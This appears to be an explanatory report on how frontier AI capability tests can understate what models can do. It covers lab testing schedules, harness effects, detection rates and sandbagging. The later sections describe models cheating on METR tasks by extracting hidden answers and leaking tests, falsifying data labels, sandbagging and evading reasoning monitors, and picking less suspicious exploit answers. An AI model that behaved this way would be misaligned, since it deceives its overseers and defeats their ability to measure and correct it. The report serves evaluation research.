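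METR's estimated doubling time for models' time horizons on software tasks depends on the period measured. *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, all at a 50% success rate. Over six months, the time horizon would grow by a factor of 1.9 at the slowest of these rates and 4.1 at the fastest. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results at an 80% success rate, starting in late 2024, or 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included.

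Recent progress is therefore faster than the long-run average on every one of these measures, though by different amounts. A lab setting a buffer has good reason to use the fastest plausible rate, because underestimating the rate could cause it to miss the crossing, whereas overestimating it would lead the lab to introduce safeguards earlier than necessary.

### What the policies require

Of the twelve safety frameworks that METR compared in December 2025, nine address how often to test. Anthropic's original 2023 policy, quoted in the commentary *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, set an unusually exact schedule. The company would test after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of training, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic later extended the three months to six, which the commentary argues weakened the policy.

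Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the looser rule, which required a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed. A model qualified if its effective compute had risen at least fourfold, or if six months of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated. The officer in charge of the policy could also order an assessment at any time.

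Effective compute combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms. A fourfold rise means a model has improved on the relevant tasks as much as its predecessor would have if Anthropic had trained it with four times the computing power.

Unlike the six-month rule, the compute rule required more frequent tests when progress sped up. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, so a fourfold rise takes about 7.6 months. At double the rate of progress, it would take 3.8 months. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no way to measure gains made after pretraining. Such gains accounted for most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A capability that doubled every four months could have grown 2.8-fold before the six-month rule required another test.

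Anthropic added some margin in other ways. Its assessment had to allow for improvements that outsiders might make to a model after testing, and staff had to forecast informally how much results would improve before the next full round of tests. If a model was just below a threshold, the company could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase. Ideally, testing and the resulting decision would take about a month.

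In its current policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the risks of its models and its reasons for going ahead with them. It also promises a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly, but it puts no number on "significantly". If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The 30 days begin with that determination, so the deadline does not limit how long Anthropic can take to discover the risk.

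Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) requires a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment, but it sets no fixed interval between assessments. Later versions of the model need another only if they are materially more capable and the company believes the gain could undermine its case that the risk is acceptable. To judge whether a version is materially more capable, staff look at factors such as its size and its scores on general benchmarks. They may also run lighter versions of the danger tests, which matter because a sudden gain in one dangerous skill may barely change the model's average score on general benchmarks.

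### Testing during training

According to METR, the frameworks typically provide for tests during training, before deployment and after it. A lab that tests only before release has no test results during the months when its staff are already using the model. Testing only then is too late for a threshold like OpenAI's Critical level, which requires safeguards during development.

Labs can test earlier by using checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Testing frequent checkpoints shortens the interval between tests and shows how fast a skill is improving. Labs can also use checkpoints to decide whether to pause training. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would compare a model in pretraining with an earlier model that already needed stronger security. If the new model caught up before that security was in place, the company would pause training.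 Google DeepMind checks for material changes in capability at the end of a post-training run, which follows pretraining. A checkpoint from before post-training may score well below the finished model, so its low score is weak evidence that the finished model will be safe.

AISI's results show how much capability can change between models, and even between versions of one model. In its test range "The Last Ones", a model starts with access to a simulated corporate network and attempts a 32-step attack. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, while Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. This checkpoint was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

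With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 could be luck. If the two checkpoints were equally good and each finished about half its attempts, about a quarter of such comparisons would show a difference at least that large in either direction. The success on "Cooling Tower" is better evidence of improvement. Both ranges simulate small networks without active defences, so neither result shows that the model could break into a hardened target. But AISI's estimate of the frontier changed even though no new model was released, and a lab that tested each model once would have missed the difference.

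### When a test fails to notice

In the worked example, the tests always drew out exactly half of a model's ability, so a large enough buffer was certain to work. Real tests can miss a dangerous capability altogether. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) treats detection as probabilistic.

Their model puts all dangers on one scale of severity, y. A frontier model's true level is y_t, the threshold is y\*, and the lab's estimate is the most severe danger that any of its tests has detected. The function r(y) gives the sensitivity of the tests at each level. To find the chance of missing a crossing, divide the distance between y\* and y_t into thin slices. The tests detect the danger in a slice of width dy with probability r(y)dy, and the lab misses the crossing only if they fail in every slice. Multiplying the chances of failure together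 gives:

P(miss) = exp(−∫ r(y) dy), with the integral running from y\* to y_t.

If the sensitivity is a constant k, the lab misses a model that is a distance d past the threshold with probability e^(−kd).

Bova and colleagues simulated danger rising by one unit per time step on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. They compared two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other, and their results fit sensitivity values of k = 2 and k = 0.5. At those values, the chance that the tests have revealed the crossing by the time a model is one unit past the threshold is 86% for the more sensitive set and 39% for the other.

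| Set-up | Sensitive tests | Weaker tests |
|---|---|---|
| Same sensitivity at every level | Almost no misses; average delay 0.5 steps | Just under 10% missed; delay 1.5 steps |
| Sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6 | About 10% missed; delay just under 0.5 steps | 40% missed; delay 1.27 steps |
| Same fall, with the threshold moved above level 6 | More than 80% missed; delay about 1 step | More than 80% missed; delay about 1 step |

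The delays count only the crossings that a lab eventually detects. This is why the weaker tests seem to get faster, with the delay falling from 1.5 steps to 1.27, even though they miss four times as many crossings. A lab that judged its tests by how quickly they had caught past crossings could mistake weaker tests for better ones.

In the simulations, detection fails in two ways. A lab may increasingly underestimate its models as their capabilities exceed what its tests can measure, or it may notice a crossing late because it has few tests for dangers beyond the threshold. If the lab tests only for severe dangers, it sees no upward trend and has little time to prepare. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current frontier and tests of more severe dangers. A lab that starts late must build the same tests in less time and knows less about the trend.

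They also simulated competition that pushes labs to spend less on new tests as models improve. Estimates from the early tests stay accurate and even improve for a while, but the error suddenly becomes large once models outgrow the tests. A good record is therefore weak evidence of how the tests will perform on the next, more capable model.

Running the same tests more often would not solve this. It would give a lab results sooner, but it wouldn't make the tests more sensitive. The simulations assume that a test that has missed a danger once will keep missing it, so new information comes only from new tests or from harder tests that a better model can now pass. That assumption is too strict, because in practice testers can sometimes find what an old test missed by rerunning it with a better harness.

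Other assumptions are too generous, namely that the tests never produce false alarms and that one scale covers every kind of danger. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. They also did not estimate the sensitivity of any real test, so their percentages can't serve as forecasts for a particular lab.

The formula shows how much a buffer helps when tests are unreliable. Suppose the lab sets its alert at level 3, two units below the danger level. By the time a model reaches level 5, there is a 98% chance that the sensitive tests will have triggered the alert, but only a 63% chance that the weaker ones will have. To raise that chance to 98%, a lab using the weaker tests would need a buffer of about eight units.

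Anthropic has relied on its models' distance from dangerous capability thresholds. In the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote that there had been "significant under-elicitation" in its tests, but that the models were far enough away for the risk of a crossing to be low. That defence was reasonable while the distance was large, but as models approach a threshold, the same weakness in the tests becomes more likely to hide a crossing.

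## Why can a test score be lower than what the model can do?

A test score depends on the test as well as the model. A model scores higher with a clear prompt, the right tools, more computing time or some training on the task, and it scores nothing if it refuses to answer. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI, argues that a capability claim that leaves out these conditions is a claim about only one test set-up. Getting any of these conditions wrong can create an elicitation gap even if the model isn't deliberately underperforming, which is a separate problem.

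### One model under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. A model gets no instructions and has to work out the aim of each game by playing it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for Astra on the same set of games, 62.7% under one harness and 99.9% under another, both published on the same day.

The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. When the record of a game gets too long, this harness replaces the older part with a summary, a process called compaction.

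| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A tester who used the Standard harness at low effort would have recorded 17.5% for a model that can solve nearly all the games. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 and the 62.7% run cost $26,098, so cost does not explain the choice of harness. ARC Prize uses the simpler Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms. That is sensible for a league table, but a lab that wants to rule out a dangerous capability needs the highest score the model can reach.

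Results from different harnesses are easy to mix up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, used a different harness for each model. With the Standard harness for both, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

In July, OpenAI found out why its model Sol had scored only 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The score had puzzled the company because Sol had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so Sol repeatedly had to work out each game from scratch. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction,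 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI already used both settings in its own products.

Sol's score improved after the official test, although the model had not changed. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra showed a gap in the same direction. OpenAI looked for a fault because the original score conflicted with other evidence it had. If staff expect a model to score low on a test of weapons knowledge and it does, they have much less reason to check the settings.

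A lab is unlikely to make this mistake with its own model, because it knows which settings it used in training. An outside evaluator that uses the same harness for every company's models is more likely to make it.

### How much computing time is enough?

Testers also limit how many tokens a model may use on each task, partly to control costs. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when the limit is much higher. The researchers, most of them at AISI, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Published results for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, typically come from attempts limited to about 64,000 tokens. The researchers allowed 5 million, and 50 million for hacking challenges. They also used compaction and let a model submit up to 999 answers in one attempt.

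Larger budgets substantially raised scores on tests of cybersecurity, advanced mathematics and command-line work, and on Humanity's Last Exam. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. Testing at a fixed budget can therefore understate the abilities of each generation of models by more than the last.

A safety buffer that assumes tests always draw out half of a model's ability will be too small if that share is falling. If a model's true ability doubles while the share that tests draw out falls from a half to a third, its score rises by only a third. AISI may have underestimated how fast hacking ability doubles in the same way, because its estimate used a fixed token limit.

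The researchers also compared the model's performance with and without feedback on whether each answer was correct. Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and a set of software-engineering tasks. Attackers can often see whether an exploit worked, so a test without such feedback may underestimate what the model could do for them.

A bigger budget does not always raise a model's score. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, a report on a testing exercise from January 2026, describes a model that hit its token limit on about 81% of the Cybench hacking tasks it failed. A much larger token budget barely improved its success rate, possibly because the model was using its tokens unproductively. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), scores on Cybench rose with spending, but on a test of defensive security work, runs that spent more did not necessarily do better.

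A tester can check whether the budget is holding the score down by plotting the score against the budget. If the score is still rising at the limit, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. A flat curve is better evidence that the model has reached its limit, though McFadyen and colleagues warn that time limits and poor handling of long records can also flatten it.

### Improvements after training

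Researchers measured gains of this kind before today's agents existed. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques for improving a finished model and sorts them into five types: tools, prompts, programs that organise the model's work, ways of choosing among several candidate answers, and better data for fine-tuning.

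Compute-equivalent gain is a way to compare techniques by how much extra training compute would have had the same effect. If a model trained with compute C performs as well with a technique as a model trained with compute C′ would without it, the technique's compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

Most of the techniques had a gain of more than 5, and some had a gain of more than 20. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt had a gain of more than 26 on one set of language tests, and asking the model to reason step by step had a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks. When a technique needed fine-tuning, the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

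These gains are large by the standards of the safety frameworks. Anthropic's earlier policy required a new assessment after a fourfold rise, and a single technique with a gain of 5 would exceed that without any new pretraining. At the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's example, a gain of 5 equals about nine months of progress and a gain of 20 equals about 16 months.

Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other researchers' papers and have little confidence in any single estimate. Each gain also applies to particular benchmarks, whereas extra training compute tends to help more generally. Current models already reason step by step and use tools, so we cannot tell from 2023 figures how much improvement remains. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that there can still be a lot. Davidson and colleagues suggested a safety buffer because others might find improvements after a release.

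### What to do with a model that cheats

Two testers can get different results from the same runs if they disagree about what counts as success. METR (2026) tried in June to measure Sol's time horizon on software tasks, and detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested in the same type of harness. In one task Sol extracted hidden source code detailing the expected answer, and it also planted code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about hidden tests.

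| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon at a 50% success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted it as failure, the standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. At a doubling time of four months, that is more than 18 months of progress.

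Counting cheating as failure can make the score too low, because Sol might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. The score can be too high if cheating counts as success, since Sol did not show the skill being tested, although getting round a test's defences is itself relevant to cyber attack. When METR discarded the attempts, it had no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

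METR considers none of the three figures robust, but it still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but METR did not get a usable measurement of whether Sol had departed from that trend.

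### How much do ten failures prove?

Chance can also hide a capability, even if the test is otherwise perfect. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest success rate still compatible with n failures, at 95% confidence, is the p for which this probability equals 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Failures in a row | Highest compatible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 50 further attempts at that rate |
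|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 50 | 6% | 95% |
| 299 | 1% | 39% |

Ten failures are weak evidence of what a persistent attacker could do. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts would fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time, but an attacker who made 50 attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

A test with many tasks can still miss a model's ability to do one of them if the model attempts each task only a few times. McFadyen and colleagues ran each of their 71 hacking challenges five times, for 355 attempts per model. If a model failed all 355, its average success rate would probably be below 1%, but its success rate on any single challenge could still be as high as 45%. A lab worried about one decisive step in an attack needs to test the model on that step many times.

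### When leaked questions raise the score

Some errors push scores up. If a test's questions and answers are in the training data, a model can recall answers it could not have worked out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cites the International AI Safety Report 2026, which lists such contamination as one reason pre-release test results can differ from real-world performance.

Suppose a fifth of the test questions have leaked into a model's training data and the model gets all of those right. If it can solve 40% of the others, it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 52%. The inflated score would probably cause a false alarm, but it could also hide later progress. If the next model trained without the leaked questions and could solve 52% of the test, it would get the same score, and the lab would see no improvement.

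Fresh questions are the usual remedy, as when OpenAI tested Astra on recently disclosed browser flaws.

### Hiding a capability to see whether tests can find it

An elicitation gap is hard to measure directly because nobody knows a model's full ability. Researchers have worked around this by hiding a known ability in a model and then trying to recover it.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to answer well if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The models' scores with the password showed their full ability. The researchers then tried to reach those scores without the password by fine-tuning models of about seven billion parameters on four main tasks: programming, mathematics, finding mistakes in code and multiple-choice questions.

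A single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability on tasks that called for long answers, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on one kind of problem could also unlock others, even ones the researchers had locked with a different password. Reinforcement learning often worked when the researchers had no good examples but could tell good answers from bad.

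Fine-tuning did not fully restore the models' abilities when the examples were often wrong or hard to imitate, however many the researchers used. For instance, the models never regained their full ability to find mistakes in code from the reference examples. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable if a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people who write the examples. OpenAI's Critical level covers threats with no ready precedent, and people may be unable to write good examples for some of them.

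*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) built on this work and on *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models, two of which had a hidden ability. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which two, without training the models, and classified only one of the five correctly. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models on up to 16 examples, it classified two correctly.

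The hidden ability was much easier to recover than to detect. Prompting was unreliable, but training on one correct answer from the test restored full performance in both models. This training sometimes raised the ordinary models' scores too, which made it harder to tell which models had hidden abilities, but that isn't a problem for a lab that only wants to know how high a model can score.

Training the models not to refuse did not recover the ability, and neither did training them on examples from other tasks. A model that no longer refuses can therefore still score below its actual ability. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons. They also caution that all of their tests had clear correct answers.

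*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes an alternative to fine-tuning that alters a model's internal signals while it runs. In one set of experiments, this recovered 90% to 101% of the hidden ability on new questions. But on a general reasoning model, the method was fragile and made the model's writing less fluent.

A real tester has no password for unlocking a model, so *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses a method that doesn't need one. The method compares a locked model's normal behaviour with its behaviour when the researchers write the opening of its answer. Writing the opening alone recovers part of the hidden ability.

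### Training a model for the worst case

Before releasing a model, a lab can test a version without refusals and train the model to be as good as possible at the dangerous task. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did both with gpt-oss-120b before releasing the model for anyone to download and modify.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges. To avoid inflated scores, they blocked websites that contained solutions and wrote a new biology test from laboratory procedures that experts had used but that could not be found online.

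On one test of long-form questions about biological threats, the release version of the model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the human expert baseline was about 20%. After the extra training, the model beat the experts on that test, but it still did worse than they did at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

The training made little difference in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused those tasks, and it failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time and tools badly. Three further techniques each added no more than four percentage points. In simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless the researchers gave it hints. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them.

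On average, the trained model still performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below the High threshold. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either area, even with robust fine-tuning.

This is good evidence that a lab can look for the elicitation gap instead of guessing its size, but it does not give an upper limit on what the model can do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited, their harnesses were simple, and they did not restore the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training. A better harness might also partly correct the model's bad time management and clumsy use of tools, as retained reasoning did for Sol.

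*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that developers should publish such results as lower bounds, along with the test conditions. It also argues that they should do this testing before they release a model's weights, because they cannot control the model afterwards.

### What the effort costs and how often labs make it

The computing for worst-case training is inexpensive by a frontier lab's standards. Wallace and colleagues considered an attacker with, for example, a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing for GPT-4 cost about $50 million, so fine-tuning at 1% of that cost would have taken $500,000.

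Thorough testing can be expensive. Running each of AISI's 71 hacking challenges 299 times would take 21,229 attempts, which could use about a trillion tokens at up to 50 million tokens each. The lab would then have to repeat the work for other dangers and later versions of the model. Testing can also require scarce expertise. Assembling the biology data for gpt-oss took more skill than a novice is likely to have.

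It is less clear how often labs make this effort. OpenAI's rules call for a version that almost never refuses, and the company gave METR access to such a version of Sol. But Wallace and colleagues observe that the developers of some earlier open-weight models, including Gemma and Llama 3, had estimated possible harm by measuring how often the released model refused unsafe requests. A refusal rate doesn't measure what the model can do once someone has trained it to stop refusing.

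The written policies don't settle the question either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For risk analysis and evaluation, the median score was 17%, and a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 39%. These scores measure what companies have promised in writing, and a company may test more or less thoroughly than its policy requires.

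## Could a model hide its capabilities from its testers?

A test can also understate a model's ability because the model deliberately underperforms, which is called sandbagging. A model that sandbags only in tests must be able to recognise them, an ability known as evaluation awareness. O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness* that the two together can make a model look less dangerous in testing than it is in use.

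Suppose a model can write working exploits and does so for ordinary users. If it recognises a dangerous capability evaluation and deliberately fails the tasks, its score stays below the indicative threshold. The developer concludes that the stronger safeguards aren't required yet, and users get a model that can still write exploits.

A low score can then mean either that the model lacks the ability or that it has the ability and did not show it, and the developer needs other evidence to decide which. A model can't fake a high score for an ability it lacks, leaving aside leaked answers and cheating. Sandbagging therefore threatens only findings that a model is below a threshold. It doesn't cast doubt on OpenAI's finding that Astra reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It could, however, undermine two findings in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026): that Astra is below Critical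 in biology, where it stayed under the threshold on all four current tests, and below High in AI self-improvement.

An open refusal lowers a score too, but testers can see it and correct for it. On a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80%. OpenAI then counted every refusal and partial answer given for safety reasons as correct, which raised the score to 90%. OpenAI can't make the same correction for a deliberately wrong answer, because it looks like an honest mistake.

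### How often do models recognise a test?

Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers and counting how often it mentions a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported with OpenAI in 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. Anthropic cites their work to support the point that a model may behave differently if it recognises an evaluation.

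Apollo tested Astra in 2026 and found that the model mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because the model showed so much awareness of being evaluated and Apollo had just three days for the work.

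Models show evaluation awareness less often when the test looks more like real work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past sessions and had Astra and Sol each produce the next step, using simulated tools. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. Astra also received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer, so the awareness that the models expressed in writing does not explain why Astra was flagged less often.

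The same method can't count cases where a model recognises a test but never writes that down. Anthropic made this point in its 2026 Risk Report, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (2026). The company thinks models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that current ways of measuring this are imperfect. It is making its tests more realistic by basing scenarios on real internal transcripts and realistic infrastructure.

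A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. Anthropic reported "concerning hints related to evaluation awareness" in Claude Opus 4.8, but these seemed to affect its behaviour only modestly. AISI observed that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, but AISI could not say how much this influenced its actions.

### Would the testers notice?

OpenAI tested whether its models could hide their capabilities by instructing them to sandbag, or deliberately underperform. On WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, both Astra and Sol lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. The same drop on a test with an indicative threshold of 80% would take a model from above the threshold to well below it.

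A second model then read their reasoning and looked for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI had also told the models to avoid detection, this monitor caught nearly 100% of the questions that Sol had got wrong on purpose, but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On 50 software tasks, it caught none of Astra's sandbagging. OpenAI also tried the first layer of its production monitoring system, which caught almost none of either model's sandbagging on the multiple-choice questions and 2.1% of Astra's on the software tasks. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

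Astra was instructed to sandbag in these tests, so the results don't show that it does so unasked. OpenAI also ran a version of the multiple-choice test that told Astra its reasoning was monitored but didn't ask it to avoid detection. The monitor that read Astra's reasoning did about as well in this version as when the instructions didn't mention monitoring. In a separate test involving attacks on planted targets, however, mentioning the monitor was enough to make Astra's written reasoning less revealing. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every successful attack.

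Astra also seems limited in what it can conceal. OpenAI asked it to secretly solve hard mathematics problems while working on coding tasks, and a monitor with access to the full record always detected this. OpenAI infers that Astra can't yet hide long reasoning inside innocent text. That is reassuring about elaborate plots, but less so about sandbagging, since deliberately getting a multiple-choice question wrong may take very little reasoning. Models are also becoming able to do more without any written reasoning. AISI estimated that Astra can solve, without writing out its reasoning, half of the competition problems that take a skilled human 30.9 minutes. The equivalent figure for Sol was 3.6 minutes, although leaked problems may have inflated Astra's result.

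Anthropic's case for its own models relies on the claim that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and it acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), considers the claim probably true for now but objects to the evidence for it, which is that the models do badly on tests of covert behaviour. A model that was good at hiding things could do badly on those tests on purpose.

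OpenAI asked its model Astra to make its cheating on impossible coding tasks either easier or harder to spot in its reasoning. Astra could make the cheating harder to spot, but apparently not easier. A model would need the second ability to win false confidence in a monitor, because it would have to look unusually transparent during the test. OpenAI still sees some potential for a misaligned model to mislead the company in this way.

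### What is a clean result worth?

If a developer checks for sandbagging and finds none, the result provides no reassurance if the check would have found nothing even when the model was sandbagging, however thorough the check looks. Alexa Pan, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discussed this problem in July 2026 when she examined Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview. Her argument concerned assessment reliability, the chance that an assessment would catch a problem that is there.

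The effect is easy to calculate. Let h be the probability, before the check, that the model is hiding a capability, and let r be the reliability of the check. If the check never raises a false alarm, then after a clean result:

P(hidden | clean) = h(1 − r) / [h(1 − r) + (1 − h)]

If each of 1,000 models has a 5% chance of hiding a capability, about 50 of them will be hiding one. A check that catches 60% of those 50 misses 20. The other 950 models also pass, so 20 of the 970 models that pass, or 2.1%, are hiding a capability. A check that catches only 10% misses 45, so 45 of the 995 models that pass are hiding one, or 4.5%, which is only slightly below the original 5%.

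| Probability before the check | After a clean result, r = 10% | r = 60% | r = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 18.4% | 9.1% | 2.4% |

The 5% is an assumption, and nobody has measured the true figure for any frontier model. A reliability of 10% is less hypothetical, because OpenAI's reasoning monitor achieved about that on the multiple-choice questions when Astra was told to avoid detection. A check would need to catch about 81% of cases to bring the probability down from 5% to 1%.

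Real checks raise false alarms, and ignoring those false alarms makes a clean result look slightly more reassuring than it is. If a check flags 10% of models that hide capabilities and 10% of models that don't, the probability that a model is hiding a capability stays at 5% after a clean result.

Evaluation awareness can lower r when a model is hiding capabilities. Suppose a check catches 80% of hidden capabilities when the model doesn't recognise the test and 10% when it does, and that models recognise one test in ten. A model that sandbags only in tests must have recognised the test, so the relevant reliability is 10%, and a check that finds nothing lowers the probability only from 5% to 4.5%. Using the average reliability of 73% would wrongly lower it to 1.4%. Mowshowitz makes a similar objection to Anthropic's claim that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its alignment assessments.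 He thinks it would undermine them much more if the model were dangerously misaligned.

METR (2026) raised the same concern when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was about the alignment assessment's ability to detect problems, which METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught, which shows that the assessment could miss even behaviour that outsiders could find.

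### Do present models have a reason to underperform?

The value of h depends on whether models have any tendency to hide what they can do. According to Kumari, Anthropic's Risk Report gives two broad reasons why a model might. It could be reluctant to behave dishonestly, and so underperform in a test that calls for deception, or it could have a misaligned aim, such as improving its chances of deployment or reducing monitoring. A person could also instruct a model to underperform.

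There is little sign so far of a sustained tendency of this kind. AISI placed Astra in a simulated AI company and found no cases of the model sabotaging safety research unprompted, and very few of it refusing to help. AISI cautions that a model may act differently outside a simulation and that it tested for only a narrow range of bad behaviour.

However, a model may spoil a piece of work without being asked to. When Apollo gave models a simulated research task about the welfare of AI systems, Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs. Astra did so in only 17 of 10,000 runs, and in none of 20,000 further runs in which the prompt explained the harm that false data would do. Falsifying data isn't the same as deliberately failing a capability test, though.

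With Mythos Preview, Anthropic found behaviour closer to sandbagging. According to a summary by hugobowne, the model had found a way to exploit a task, considered several answers and submitted one that looked less suspicious. Its stated reason was to avoid suspicion of cheating, with no mention of looking less capable. Anthropic called the overall pattern concerning and had not seen it in earlier models, which may have found fewer chances to cheat. If the less suspicious answer is also weaker, the tester records too low a score, whatever the model's reason.

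People inside the labs disagree about how to read such signs. Transformer, an AI publication, quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra is sandbagging on safety-related tasks "it doesn't like". Williams is well placed to see signs of it, but a statement of worry is much weaker evidence than a measured rate of sandbagging. His concern also differs from the usual picture of a scheming model. Mowshowitz thinks developers would probably catch conscious sandbagging over time but could more easily miss a model that does poor work because it lacks motivation. Such a model has no intention to fail, so it might never write one down. He believes this already happens to some extent, though probably not enough to be a serious problem by itself.

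### What the developers' checks cover

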